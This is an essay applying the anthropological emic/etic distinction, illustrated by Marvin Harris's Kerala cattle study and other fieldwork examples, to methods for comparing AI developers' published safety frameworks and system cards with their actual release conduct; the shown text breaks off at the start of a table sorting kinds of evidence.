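# AI developers' safety statements and their release conduct, read through the emic and etic distinction

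## The emic and etic distinction, and the documents AI developers publish

Emic and etic accounts are two ways of describing what people think and do. An emic account uses categories the people described use and accept, and a researcher establishes it by asking them. An etic account uses the observer's categories, whether or not those people accept them. The American linguist Kenneth Pike coined both words in the 1950s. The anthropologist Marvin Harris later made comparing emic and etic accounts a central task of cultural materialism, his research programme for finding the causes of social life in material conditions.

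AI developers suit this kind of comparison. Since 2023, several of the largest have published documents describing which dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they will do if they find them. The same companies release models on known dates, to known groups of users, with safeguards that outsiders can often examine. Anyone can compare the two records, and journalists and watchdog groups regularly do. Harris worked out what such a comparison can establish, and where it tends to go wrong, in the cases of farmers and schoolchildren. His rules are stricter than the usual check of words against deeds.

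### Pike's two words

Pike divided his career between the University of Michigan and the Summer Institute of Linguistics, a Christian organisation that translates the Bible into lesser-known languages. A linguist writing down an unfamiliar language needs two descriptions of its sounds. Phonetics describes speech sounds and how the body produces them, in a notation meant to serve every language. Phonemics describes the contrasts that matter to the speakers of one language. *Emic and etic* (Mostowlansky and Rota, 2020) illustrates the difference with the English r. Replacing the r in *rip* with an l produces a different word, *lip*, so r and l are separate units for English speakers. A Scot and a Londoner also pronounce the r in *great* quite differently, but listeners hear the same word. A phonetician can record both differences with instruments, but has to rely on speakers' judgement to learn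 which one matters in English.

Pike dropped the "phon-" from "phonemic" and "phonetic" and applied the resulting terms to human conduct in general. He wanted to treat speech and other activity as a single whole, and to find the units of conduct that correspond to phonemes. In one of his examples, two speakers make the same statement in a parliament, one to help a bill through and the other to delay it. An etic description that records only the words and the setting would be the same for both, but they are different acts, and an observer has to know the speakers' purposes to tell them apart.

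Pike's working method favored the emic standpoint, although he compared the emic and etic to the paired images of a stereoscope, which suggests that he thought them equals. An observer who arrives among strangers has only etic categories to start with, and Pike thought the job from then on was to replace them with emic ones. *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction* (Harris, 1976) quotes him as saying that a wholly emic description finally replaces the etic one "in principle, but probably never in practice". His model was linguistics, where a phonetic transcription gives access to a language and is valuable for the phonemes it helps to uncover. He expected the study of conduct to work the same way, because he thought that attitudes, motives and interests explained conduct, and these have to be understood from inside.

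### What Harris changed

Harris kept the terms emic and etic but dropped the ranking of one above the other. He wrote that in cultural materialism, etic analysis leads to the discovery of etic structures, and the researcher doesn't try to convert either kind of account into the other. The aim is to explain why the two diverge in some places and converge in others. Harris wanted etic findings in their own right because conduct can fall into patterns that no participant intended or would describe if asked. He argued this from the deaths of male calves in Kerala, in southern India.

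*Cultural Materialism* (Harris, 1979) distinguishes emic from etic work by who makes the final judgment. In emic work the informant is the "ultimate judge", and a description is adequate if the people it describes accept it as real, meaningful or appropriate. In etic work the observers judge the categories by whether they lead to productive theories about why societies differ or resemble each other. An etic researcher may therefore measure and juxtapose things in ways that informants find improper or pointless.

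Harris rejected the idea that etic means objective and emic means subjective. Researchers can study people's own categories rigorously or apply outside categories carelessly. He also denied that etic facts are more real than emic ones, since everything people experience or do is real. He claimed only that some of it explains more than the rest. Informants can supply etic evidence too, when they report who was present, where and for how long in answer to the observer's own scheme of questions.

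### The four cells

Harris called thoughts and feelings mental, and bodily movements and their effects behavioural. This distinction is separate from the one between emic and etic, though it is close to a common shorthand that takes emic to mean what people say and etic to mean what they do. Both the mental and the behavioural can have an emic or an etic description, which makes four combinations. Harris (1985), in *El materialismo cultural*, the Spanish edition of the 1979 book, sets them out in a table filled with statements about the Kerala calves.

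Harris discusses a more everyday example, a household census, in the same chapter. If a census-taker asks who lives in a house, the answer will follow the local idea of "living here". In Brazil that idea left out godchildren and servants, even those who lived in the house permanently, so Harris had to write special instructions about them for his assistant. If a couple, their two children, a godchild and a servant all slept in a house every night, the answer based on the local idea would count four people instead of six.

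| | Emic | Etic |
|---|---|---|
| **Behavioural** | "Four of us live here," the mother answers. | Six people sleep in the house every night. |
| **Mental** | "A servant isn't one of the household," she explains. | From many such answers, the census-taker infers a rule nobody has stated: people count only if they can inherit. |

The mother's answer of four is an emic statement about conduct, and it is correct given what she means by living somewhere. Harris thought that people's descriptions of their own conduct are seldom pure fiction. When Indian farmers explain how to transplant rice or get milk from a reluctant cow, their accounts are as accurate as any ethnographer's. Where emic and etic accounts differ, he took the size of the gap as an index of how mystified people are about what goes on around them. The census example is a reason to be careful with that index. The mother knows who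 sleeps in her house, but she and the census-taker are counting different things, so the gap of two people comes entirely from their definitions.

Professional observers can disagree in the same way. Harris describes a disagreement between two anthropologists, John Fischer and Ward Goodenough, over households on Truk, an island group in the Pacific. In some of these households, a married man lived with his father, who was living with his own mother-in-law. Fischer classed this as patrilocal residence, meaning that a couple lives with the husband's father. Goodenough classed it as avunculocal, meaning that a couple lives with the husband's mother's brother, although that brother lived elsewhere. He reasoned that the people of Truk traced descent through women and so, by their own principles, could not be practising patrilocal residence. Harris read Fischer's classification as etic and Goodenough's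 as emic. He thought Fischer's was at least as good, because residence on Truk was moving away from the traditional rule. An analyst who labels each household according to that rule will have trouble noticing such a change.

### The children with one shoe

Etic claims about mental life are the hazardous kind, because the observer says what is in other people's heads without their agreement. Harris's warning comes from his fieldwork in a small Brazilian town, where he saw children arrive at school wearing only one shoe. When he asked why, they blushed and said the bare foot was hurt, but he could never see anything wrong with it. He drew what looked like a sensible conclusion: the children liked to go barefoot, the school did not allow it, and wearing one shoe was their compromise.

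He learned he was wrong when he questioned the children and their parents, who all thought two shoes were better than one. The families were poor, and two siblings could share a pair by wearing one shoe each.

The shorter version that Harris published in 1976 leaves out the sore foot, and the observer simply guesses before he asks. In the fuller version, in *El materialismo cultural*, Harris had asked, and he was right to disbelieve the children's answer. But knowing that the answer was untrue didn't tell him their reasons, and the mismatch between what they said and what he saw of their feet led him to the wrong ones. He corrected his mistake by asking more questions of more people.

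Harris also cautions against the kind of psychoanalyst who sees anxiety in a patient who arrives early, compulsion in one who is punctual and hostility in one who is late. If any arrival time would count as a symptom, the arrival time is not evidence of one. Critics of companies can make the same mistake if they read a quick release as greed and a delayed one as a publicity stunt. Harris still accepted inferring motives from conduct, but he advised doing it sparingly and not answering every explanation people give of themselves with an etic alternative.

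### Infrastructure, and why rules do not predict conduct

Harris wanted to explain social life as well as describe it, and he looked for causes on three levels. Infrastructure is the means of production and reproduction: how people get food and energy from their surroundings, and how many children they raise. Structure is the organisation of households and political life, including who works for whom and who governs. Superstructure includes art, ritual, sport, science, beliefs and values. According to Elwell's *The Cultural Materialist Research Strategy*, infrastructure "probabilistically determines" structure, and structure determines superstructure in the same way. Harris had earlier called this principle infrastructural determinism, but he softened the name after critics objected that it was too deterministic.

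Elwell treats the principle mainly as an order of search. A researcher who wants to explain a widespread practice or belief looks first at infrastructure, then at structure if a diligent search there fails, and last at ideas. Institutions and beliefs can also slow or stop a change in infrastructure. Elwell adds that powerful people encourage ideas that suit their position, so an analyst should identify those people early.

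A principle that sets an order of search is useful but hard to disprove. If infrastructure explains nothing in a given case, the researcher moves to the next level, and the case does not count against the principle. So anyone who claims that money or competition caused a particular act has to show the link in that case, because the principle alone cannot support the claim.

Harris also made the sharper claim that knowing people's rules does not let an observer predict what they will do. He defended it in 1976 against the linguist Robbins Burling, who judged rules of residence or grammar by how well they accounted for observable facts. Harris replied that "account for" can mean two things. It can mean capturing what people regard as proper, which an observer tests by asking them. Suppose an observer knows that a people forbids sex between close relatives, and predicts that they also forbid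 marriage between certain cousins. If informants say that such a marriage is fine, the observer has the rule wrong. "Account for" can also mean forecasting events, such as who will actually move in with whom, and a rule that always matches informants' judgements can still fail to do that.

The claim supplied the title of a separate article, first published in English in 1975. Its Spanish version, *Por que el perfecto conocimiento de todas las reglas*, criticises models that treat rules, plans or programmes inside people's heads as the main determinant of conduct. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because people often do follow their rules. Knowing that cars keep to the left in Britain, for example, is a very good guide to where the cars will be. Harris accepted that ideas and conduct are systematically related, but insisted that researchers will probably miss these relations unless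 they first record the ideas and the conduct separately. That requirement is useful for anyone studying a company's written rules. A close reading may show exactly what the company would count as compliance, but the reader will still need an independent record of what the company did.

### The debate of 1988

Pike and Harris met in public in 1988, before an audience of about six hundred at the annual meeting of the American Anthropological Association in Phoenix, Arizona. Pike objected to the foundation of Harris's programme. As quoted by Mostowlansky and Rota, he held that scholars are "creatures of their scientifically and naturally categorized linguistic environment", and they may not notice how local their own point of view is. A census form, for example, uses distinctions that one community has learned to find meaningful, which is the kind of category the word "emic" was coined to describe.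 If Pike was right, an etic account is the emic account of scientists and has no special standing to correct anyone else's.

Harris gave several answers over the years, of uneven quality. In Phoenix he warned that if scientific concepts were simply emic, "the very notion of etics would have to be abandoned", and the hope of a science of social life with it. Someone on Pike's side could accept that consequence. In 1976 Harris had granted the objection "a grain of truth" and then treated the rest as a revival of Bishop Berkeley's idealism, the doctrine that things exist only in minds. That comparison does not answer Pike, who doubted that the observer's way of dividing up conduct was neutral but had not denied that conduct exists outside the observer's head.

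Harris's better answer was that scientific categories must support general theories that predict events or correctly reconstruct past ones, and that observers should drop categories that fail to do so. In *El materialismo cultural* he conceded that scientists are full of prejudices and hidden purposes, and his remedy was to make them face their critics and rivals. He also thought that some questions about what happened have answers, whatever community is asking. He discusses the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which the people involved in a violent encounter, and an onlooker, each give a different version of it. A camera at the scene would not have captured the whole truth, he wrote, but it would have given a sound basis for deciding which version was closest to the truth, or whether all were false.

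This gives the etic account a more modest standing than Harris wanted. Observers choose their categories, and the people they observe may reject them for good reasons. But observers can state their categories openly, so that others can apply them to the same material and check whether they get the same result. Likewise, outside groups that grade AI companies choose what to measure based on their own concerns, and their grades deserve weight to the extent that a second grader using the same documents and criteria would reach them too.

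The Phoenix meeting did not settle the dispute, and anthropologists largely lost interest in it soon afterwards. Postcolonial and poststructuralist work drew the discipline away from the kind of comparative science Harris wanted, and some colleagues came to see him as old-fashioned. Many anthropologists still use "emic" loosely to mean the point of view of the people they talk to, but "etic" has mostly dropped out of use. Because Harris's scheme is contested, it is safer for a study of companies to use only his distinction between kinds of description, which does not depend on his theory of causes.

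### What AI developers publish

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The three have similar designs. Each developer identifies areas in which a model could do severe harm, typically biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. For each area it describes one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stated safeguards or a halt. A threshold might be the ability to give a person with little training real help in making a biological weapon.

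Developers then test their models against the thresholds. If a model reaches one, the framework may call for filters that block dangerous requests, tighter security against theft of the model, or holding the model back. The company that wrote the threshold usually also decides whether a model has reached it, sometimes with advice from outside testers. That decision depends heavily on how the company interprets its own terms, including ordinary words such as "model" and "deploy".

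A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes for a model. A framework applies to models the company may not have built yet, whereas a system card covers one model and the tests its developer ran on it. When comparing a company's statements with its conduct, the card's text counts as a set of statements, and whether the company published it on the day of release, weeks later or not at all counts as conduct.

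Many companies wrote frameworks because they had promised to. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, hosted by the governments of South Korea and the United Kingdom, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with firms from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. A few more companies joined later. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each was to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it would keep risks below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary and let each company set its own thresholds, so a signatory could keep the promise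 to publish with either a demanding framework or a loose one.

Release conduct covers whether a developer releases a model, when and to whom, and with which safeguards and documents. Before comparing that conduct with a framework, a reader has to establish what the framework commits the company to. Harris, who extended etic analysis to speech, relied on surface meaning for this, which is what an utterance conveys to any competent speaker of the language, whatever its author privately intended. A divergence is a mismatch between the surface meaning of a statement and the conduct it covers. The term does not imply bad faith, because the mismatch looks the same from outside whether the company lied, changed its mind, or read its own sentence differently from everyone else.

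## The Kerala cattle study

Harris's main example of people saying one thing and doing another comes from Trivandrum district in Kerala, near the southern tip of India. Farmers there told him they would never shorten the life of one of their cattle, yet their male calves died about twice as often as their female calves. He describes this in a few paragraphs of his 1979 book, as part of a longer dispute about Indian cattle that he had started in the 1960s without meeting any of the farmers.

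### The sacred cattle paper

In a 1966 paper on the cultural ecology of India's sacred cattle, Harris disputed the common view that the Hindu ban on killing cattle leaves the country with millions of useless animals. He pointed out that cattle pull ploughs and give milk, and that households burn their dung as fuel and spread it on fields. The animals live largely on stubble and scraps that people cannot eat. He concluded that the ban was far less harmful to poor farmers than outsiders supposed. He also admitted in the paper that he had never been to India.

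The admission is less damaging than it sounds, because anyone can study published livestock figures from a desk. But Harris, working from New York, could not ask farmers what they thought they were doing. The figures gave him etic evidence, but he had gathered no emic evidence himself. The Kerala interviews filled that gap for one district.

The economist Alan Heston, one of the paper's critics, accepted that cows do important work but thought India would be better off with fewer of them. Harris replied that thinning the herds would eliminate small farmers and benefit larger ones. Greenwood (1984), in *The Taming of Evolution*, thought Harris was right to ask who would lose, and credited him with making researchers take sacred cows seriously, but criticized his method. Harris's argument depended on fine adjustments in particular places, but he described an ecosystem the size of India, which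 made the description vague. He also left his concepts loosely defined and argued, in Greenwood's view, more like an advocate than a scientist.

Scholars of religion objected that Harris had left out what the cow means to Hindus. Korom (2000), in *Holy Cow!*, quotes the geographer Frederick Simoons, who held that "textual evidence strongly supports the primacy of religious concerns" in the rise of the sacred cow. The texts also show that priests of the Vedic period, which began around 1500 BCE, ate consecrated beef. By Korom's account, the cow became inviolable only in the early centuries of the Common Era.

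These objections weaken the Kerala example less than they weaken the 1966 paper, because Harris was claiming less. He only had to find out whether farmers in one district treated their calves as they said they did. He did not have to explain why Hindus came to revere cows or work out how many cows India should have.

### From the farmers' rule to the missing males

Every farmer Harris interviewed said that he would never deliberately shorten an animal's life, and that it would never occur to him to kill one or let it starve. All of them upheld the Hindu prohibition on slaughter, and they repeatedly told Harris that every calf has a right to live, whatever its sex. The rule they described went beyond slaughter, because a farmer who let a calf starve would also break it.

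Harris then compared these statements with the cattle's reproductive histories, which record the calves born and what became of them. Besides the difference in death rates, he found only 67 males for every 100 females among cattle under a year old. Cows bear males and females in roughly equal numbers, so about a third of the expected males were missing.

The farmers already knew that males died more often. They said males were weaker and fell ill more easily. When Harris asked why, some answered that males ate less than females. A few suggested this was because people let them spend only a few seconds at their mother's udder. None of them went on to say, as Harris did, that farmers raise the females and discard the males because Kerala has little demand for draught animals.

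Most of this explanation came from the farmers. Harris added the last link, and he did not need to show that anyone had lied. Even the claim that males are weaker may be true, since a calf that suckles for only a few seconds will be weak. The milk it left was also useful, since Kerala produced only about half the milk it needed in the early 1980s, according to Frontline's *Beef without borders*.

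Male calves might still be frailer for reasons unrelated to their treatment. *Factors Influencing Calf Growth and Mortality in Field and Organised Farms*, a thesis from Kerala, followed calves to six months of age and found that males on two institutional farms grew faster than males in ordinary villages, so conditions clearly affect how well male calves do. But the farm calves were also heavier at birth, before anyone could have restricted their suckling, and comparing males with males cannot show whether villagers favour females.

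Harris's better evidence against the idea that males are naturally weaker came from Uttar Pradesh, in the north, where the economy and ecology are different. He reported more than 200 oxen for every 100 cows among adult cattle there. If males were simply weaker, they should be scarce there too. The Hindu prohibition on slaughter applies in both states, so it cannot explain why males are missing in one and females in the other, but the states' different needs for oxen can.

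The comparison is inexact, however, because the Kerala ratio is for calves in their first year and the Uttar Pradesh ratio is for adults, whose numbers also depend on buying and selling. A region that needs oxen can import them. To show that farmers in Uttar Pradesh neglect female calves, one would want the ratio there for animals under a year old.

Harris also did not say how many farmers or calves his account of Kerala covered, so readers cannot judge how much chance might have affected the ratio. He returned to the subject with two Indian economists in *Bovine Sex and Species Ratios in India* (Vaidyanathan, Nair and Harris 1982), which extended the question from one district to the whole country. *Current Anthropology* published the paper with comments from other scholars.

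### Dead or sold

A shortage of young males does not by itself show that they died. Nair points out in *Supply Responses in the Livestock Economy of Kerala* that livestock numbers change through births, deaths and disposals, which include sales. Kerala had no complete ban on slaughter when Harris was writing. *Economic and Political Weekly* reported in *Demand for total ban on cow slaughter in Kerala and West Bengal* (1979) that Vinoba Bhave, a follower of Gandhi, was fasting to obtain one. Frontline, writing after 2001, described Kerala farmers who were reluctant to keep male calves because the animals had value only as meat and fattening them on bought feed was unprofitable, so the calves went to meat traders.

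Deaths alone could explain Harris's ratio only if losses were very heavy. Suppose cows bear 100 calves of each sex, and a quarter of the females and half of the males die within the year. That leaves 75 females and 50 males, or 67 males per 100 females, which is Harris's figure. If the death rates were 10 and 20 per cent, the ratio would be 89 per 100, and sales would have to account for the rest of the gap. Losses as heavy as those in the first example do seem to occur. In Village Square's *The unsuitable boy of India's cattle economy*, a farmer in Gujarat, in western India, says that two of every four newborn males die within six months.

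Farmers also had reasons to hide a sale. Batra (1981), in *Cows and Cow-slaughter in India*, cites reports from the 1920s about Gurgaon, in the north, where owners in villages with strong public opinion sold useless cattle after dark and the next morning blamed a thief whom nobody could trace. In Hoshiarpur, also in the north, a man who sold such an animal could lose the right to smoke with his neighbours. A farmer under such pressure might well tell a visiting anthropologist that a calf he had sold had died.

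This is a problem for the death rate, because a cow's history would normally come from its owner. It is less of a problem for the sex ratio, since a visitor can count the calves in a shed without asking what happened to the others. The divergence remains in either case, because knowingly selling a calf to a butcher shortens its life as surely as keeping it from the udder. But if many of the males were sold, Harris was wrong to describe starvation as the main way farmers got rid of them.

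### Whether the farmers meant it

Harris called the practice "bovicide", the killing of cattle, and thought the farmers were in effect following an unspoken rule to let male calves starve when feed was scarce. The calf figures cannot establish this claim about what was in the farmers' minds. The ratio would be the same whether each farmer had planned the deaths or had only picked up the local habit of pulling male calves away early, without thinking about the result.

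Mostowlansky and Rota, summarising the study, write that farmers "actively cull" the males by pulling them from the teat. Harris's evidence for this was weaker than the phrase suggests. He noted that nobody mentioned the low demand for draught animals, but he did not report suggesting that explanation to the farmers and having them reject it. When he did question the Brazilian schoolchildren and their parents about the missing shoes, he found that his theory was wrong.

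The farmers may have known more than they volunteered. The veterinary researcher Stewart Odend'hal, whom Korom quotes, believed that Indian villagers managed their cattle and land more efficiently than any visiting expert could suggest. People that skilled would probably notice how a calf is affected by getting only a few seconds at the udder. The farmer in Gujarat kept only female cattle to produce milk efficiently, but said that the males "naturally die". He may have been hiding something, or he may have thought of his breeding policy and the deaths as separate matters.

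Greenwood objected to Harris's general habit of treating people's own reasons as disguises over the "naked truths" of material life. Greenwood argued that people in other cultures are no less intelligent than anthropologists, so there is no reason they should be unable to understand what they are doing. The Kerala interviews support this objection, since the farmers understood most of the process and some described it.

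Harris had a good reply about conduct, because a description of behaviour does not depend on motives. If a farmer regularly takes male calves off the udder after a few seconds and they die of hunger, he is starving them, whatever he intends. This conflicts with the rule against letting a calf starve, but it does not show that anyone deliberately shortened a life, because that part of the rule is about intention.

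### What the rule still did

The farmers' religion may still have affected their conduct. Batra argued that politics and society shaped reverence for the cow more than economics did, and gave examples of the real hardship it caused people. Farmers who wanted better cattle refused to castrate poor-quality bulls that their neighbours held sacred. One man who castrated bulls for the government said that his community had boycotted him for ten years. When a bull gored a clerk in Bareilly, a policeman with a gun did not dare to harm it, and labourers eventually roped it and tied it to a tree.

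Bareilly is in Uttar Pradesh, where Harris found cows outnumbered two to one, so strong reverence and a lopsided herd can exist in the same place. In Kerala, too, the rule seems to have affected how unwanted calves died. Harris reported that farmers did not slaughter them, though slaughter would have been quicker and would have saved the little milk the calves drank. The economy explains which sex became scarce, while the religious rule helps explain why the calves were killed slowly and why nobody described it as killing.

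### Four conditions for an informative comparison

Four features of the Kerala case made it possible to learn from comparing the farmers' words with their conduct. The same features can be used to check a comparison between a company's safety policy and its releases.

1. The rule was clear. An outsider could tell what would break it, at least for the part about starving calves. A company's policy meets this condition if readers with no stake in the matter would agree on which releases it forbids. If they would not, an apparent breach may only be a difference in definitions.

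2. The count did not depend on the farmers' word. Anyone could have checked the sex ratio by looking at living animals, although the death rate was less secure. For a company, release dates and published documents meet the condition. Its own statement that it applied the promised safeguards does not.

3. There were many cases. Calves of both sexes die, so one dead male would have shown nothing about how farmers treated males. A single late or missing safety report may likewise be an accident, and it takes a run of releases to show a practice.

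4. Material conditions varied while the rule stayed the same. Without Uttar Pradesh, Harris would have had a mismatch in Kerala and a plausible story about its cause. The variation has to be reasonably clean, too. The Indian news site Scroll.in describes a later fall in the number of male cattle, as tractors replaced draught animals. Vigilante attacks had wrecked the cattle markets over the same period, so the fall cannot show how much was due to tractors alone. With companies, the useful comparison is between similar commitments under different commercial pressure, and it fails in the same way if the commitments or the models changed at the same time.

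## Whether a published safety document is an emic account

Harris learned the Kerala farmers' rule by asking them about it, and he could ask again when an answer was incomplete. Someone studying an AI developer usually starts from a document, with nobody to ask about a puzzling sentence. Safety researchers, lawyers, policy staff and executives may all have worked on the document, and they expected regulators, customers, employees and critics to read it. It is therefore unclear whether a safety framework is an emic account at all, or whether it can be compared with a company's releases as Harris compared the farmers' answers with what happened to their calves.

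A published safety document does not seem to be an emic account by Harris's definition. In 1976 Harris tied emic work to an actual or potential conversation, in which a researcher and an informant discuss a subject until the researcher understands how the informant organises it. He harshly criticised colleagues who skipped this conversation, including some who had worked out rules for kinship terms in the Trobriand Islands, in the Pacific, while living in New Haven and relying on published reports of informants who were anonymous or dead. Such rules might be correct, but Harris thought their standing was unclear because the people proposing them could not ask an islander about a doubtful case and check whether the rule predicted the answer. An analyst who reads safety frameworks without talking to the developers is in much the same position.

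A safety framework can be defended as an emic account because it uses the company's own categories, as an emic account must. Harris criticised a colleague, Mary Black, for assuming that complex emic structures must be unconscious. He gave the rules of etiquette, sport, religious ritual, bureaucracies and governments as examples of important systems that people hold consciously. A safety framework looks like a system of this kind, and it is already written down.

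A written rule does not show how the people it governs regard it. Pike's example of a rule that speakers can state outright was "don't use double negatives". Many English speakers could recite it, and plenty of them break it. An interviewer could find out whether they regard it as a real rule, a rule for school essays or mere pedantry, but nobody could learn that from a grammar book. A framework likewise contains the company's categories, but someone would have to question the staff to learn how they understand and apply them.

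### A dog, a radio and an eight-year-old

Harris had once thought that nobody could study meaning without such questioning, and as late as 1968 he wrote that etic research could not reach meanings, purposes and motives. He withdrew this in 1976, in an argument with the linguist Dell Hymes, who held that outsiders could not identify messages without the participants' understanding of them. Harris replied that people who study animals routinely identify messages without it. Primatologists worked out that a chimpanzee's bark means danger by watching when chimpanzees bark and what follows. Humans can also answer questions, so a researcher can study what their messages mean on the surface and then, separately, ask what the speaker and hearer took them to mean.

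Harris's evidence came from a project that put video cameras in the homes of four low-income families in New York City, two white and two Black. According to Wang (2011), in *Register to the Papers of Marvin Harris*, the cameras ran 24 hours a day for two to four weeks, and Harris and his assistants then coded what people did. They wanted to know who gave orders in each household and who obeyed, so they counted requests and the responses to them. "Request" was the researchers' category, and it covered calls for attention ("Mom!"), for action ("Take the garbage out") and for information ("What time is it?"). The coders, several of whom were not native speakers of English, recognised requests by grammar and tone, such as a missing pronoun or a rising voice.

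One morning a mother told her eight-year-old son 12 times between 10:50 and 11:24 to stop teasing the dog or keep away from it. Between 10:40 and 11:29 she also asked him 13 times to leave the radio alone, the last three in the same minute. He ignored her, which was not unusual. In the households that the project had covered by 1976, people failed to comply with roughly three in every five requests.

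Anyone who knows English can code "Turn it off right now" as a request to turn something off. It is much harder to tell whether the mother seriously expected her son to do it. Harris argued that her repeated requests didn't prove she was serious in the way that a prisoner's repeated escape attempts would, because she could easily have turned the radio off herself or put the boy and the dog in different rooms. Perhaps she only wanted to show disapproval, or was punishing herself by making requests she knew would fail. The boy may have thought she wasn't serious, or he may have thought she was and rejected her authority. Harris concluded that only asking them could settle such questions, and that the surface meaning of the requests would be the same whatever they answered.

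Harris anticipated the objection that surface meaning might itself be emic, since English words mean what they do because English speakers use them that way, and that his coders were therefore relying on native judgements. He answered that observers who know the language can identify a request without questioning anybody, and that translation extends this ability to foreign languages. His answer works for "leave him alone" but less well for private vocabulary. A coder with perfect English might not know that "in a minute" means "no" in a particular family, and AI companies have a good deal of private vocabulary. Harris's article also gives no figure for how often his coders agreed with each other, which is an important omission because the method depends on surface meaning being plain.

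### Coding a promise

A coder can apply the same procedure to a company's promise in a safety framework, noting who has to act, what triggers the duty, what they have to do, by when, and how firmly the company has committed itself. "We will publish a system card when we release a new model" is a promise to act at a particular time. If the company writes "we aim to publish" instead, it has promised only to try, and a missing card is weaker evidence against the company. The coder should use the framework's own definition of a word, even an odd one, and the ordinary meaning if the framework doesn't define it. If careful readers still disagree, the coder should record both readings, because choosing the one that makes the company look worse (or better) would prejudge the case.

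It also helps to code the promise before looking at the releases. Harris wanted researchers to record ideas and conduct separately before relating them, and the order matters here because a reader who already knows that a card came out three weeks late will be tempted to read a deadline into a sentence that doesn't state one.

None of this shows what the people behind the promise believed. If a developer promises a card with every new model and then publishes several late, its managers may never have meant to keep the promise, may have given the safety team too few people to finish the work, or may have thought the models were not new. If a finished card had been sitting on somebody's computer on release day, the company, like the mother beside the radio, would have had an easy way to get the result it had asked for. An observer could fairly suspect that something besides the stated aim had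 influenced the company, but would still not know what.

Finding out requires elicitation, and Harris's account of emic method suggests how to do it. An interviewer could vary one feature of a release at a time and ask staff whether the difference matters, as linguists do with *rip* and *lip*. For example, the interviewer could ask whether a new system card is needed for a cheaper version of an existing model, for the same model with a new ability to use a web browser, or for a preview open to anyone who signs up. If the analyst expected from reading the framework that the preview would need one, but staff say it does not, the analyst has misunderstood the rule as staff hold it. The published promise may still cover the preview, so the company could be in breach even though its employees saw nothing wrong.

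Few outsiders can hold such interviews, so most rely on other sources. Witnesses in court answer questions under oath, but lawyers have usually prepared them. Internal messages were not meant for the public, although employees who expect a lawsuit may write with one in mind. Former employees can explain how a rule worked in practice, but they may know only one team's practice, and some have grievances or own shares in the company. Occasionally someone explains a policy at length in public, as Holden Karnofsky did for Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment. Such an account comes closer to the reasoning than the policy does, but its writer still chose which questions to answer.

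Interviews have a weakness too. Mostowlansky and Rota quote Harris's 1968 complaint that ethnographers teach their informants how to teach the ethnographers to think in emic terms, meaning that interviewees learn what kind of answer the interviewer wants. Company employees with media training would presumably learn this quickly. Asking several people about particular launches works better than asking a manager for the company's philosophy.

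### Whose view is the company's

A farmer can speak for his own cattle, but it is less clear who can speak for a company with thousands of employees. Harris touched on this problem in passing when he remarked that it can be revealing to compare the rules stated by a bureaucratic organisation's officials with those stated by its workers, citing an unpublished thesis on waste collectors. He thought the same of comparing the rules stated by men and women, or by landowners and peasants.

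An executive at an AI company might say that no model ships without the safety team's approval, while an engineer on that team might say that the team is expected to approve each model by its launch date. Both could be sincere. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, describes pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. It proposes that auditors interview staff in safety, security, policy and product to learn how decisions are made in practice as well as under official policy. It also calls for auditors to know how a company's documents came to be written and what incentives their writers faced. This is close to Harris's comparison of officials and workers, except that auditors can also ask for records of the decision.

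A published promise belongs to the company, so the company's conduct can be compared with it without knowing what anyone there believed. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments were all expected to publish a framework, and a missing one was a divergence whether or not the chief executive thought frameworks were useful. But a writer who claims that "the company believed the model was safe" needs to name the people, or at least the department, and give evidence that they believed it.

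A hypothetical developer illustrates how the four kinds of description apply. In its framework, the developer promises to publish a system card with every major release, and an outsider has interviewed one of its managers.

| | Emic | Etic |
|---|---|---|
| **Behavioural** | "We publish a card with every major release," the manager answers. | The company released ten models last year. Four had no card on the day. |
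| **Mental** | "A cheaper version of an old model isn't a major release," she explains. | From the dates, an analyst infers a rule nobody has stated: skip the card when a rival has just launched. |

If all four models without a card were cheaper versions of old ones, the manager's answer is correct in her own terms, as the Brazilian mother's count of her household was in hers. Readers can still object that "major" normally means something else, or that the company should have defined it. The analyst's inferred rule is the kind of guess that went wrong with the one-shoed schoolchildren, and the obvious next step is to ask the manager about it. The framework fits neither of the emic cells, because nobody obtained it by asking.

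### When companies answer outsiders' questions

Whether an account is emic or etic does not depend simply on whether it comes from inside or outside the company, though the table could give that impression. Harris warned against this assumption because informants can also answer in the observer's categories, as they did in his Brazilian census. He took another example, about social networks, from the anthropologist Roger Sanjek. Informants who name the people who matter to them give an emic account of their network. If the researcher gets them to recall everyone they dealt with, including people they consider unimportant, the account is etic, even though it still comes from the informants' memory.

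A company asked which outside experts contributed to the safety of a model will likewise name the ones it considers significant. If it is asked to list every outside group that had access before release, with dates and the version each group received, it supplies etic data. Questionnaires of the second kind already exist. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, includes a company survey with sixteen questions about whistleblowing policies, six about external safety testing before deployment and three about models in internal use. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI tools at work.

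Sometimes a company writes the questions its staff answer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of an Anthropic risk report. For that review, Anthropic supplied the questions from an internal survey on how its staff used its models, along with details of how it had followed up with participants. Without the questions, a reviewer could not tell whether employees had described their work in their own terms or fitted it into categories that management had chosen.

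Putting the questions in the observer's categories makes the answers easier to compare, but it doesn't make them true. A company can leave things out of a form as easily as out of its own press release, and Harris admitted that relying on informants for etic descriptions was a compromise. Whether a statement is emic or etic depends on whose categories it uses, but its reliability, which usually matters more when studying companies, depends partly on whether anyone else can check it.

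### Sorting evidence by its dependence on the company

In Kerala, a visitor could count the living calves but had to rely on the farmer's account of how the others had died. Evidence about AI developers also varies in how far outsiders can check it for themselves, and the range is wider.

| Evidence about conduct | What the company controls |
|---|---|
| When a model came out, at what price and for whom | Very little once the model is public |
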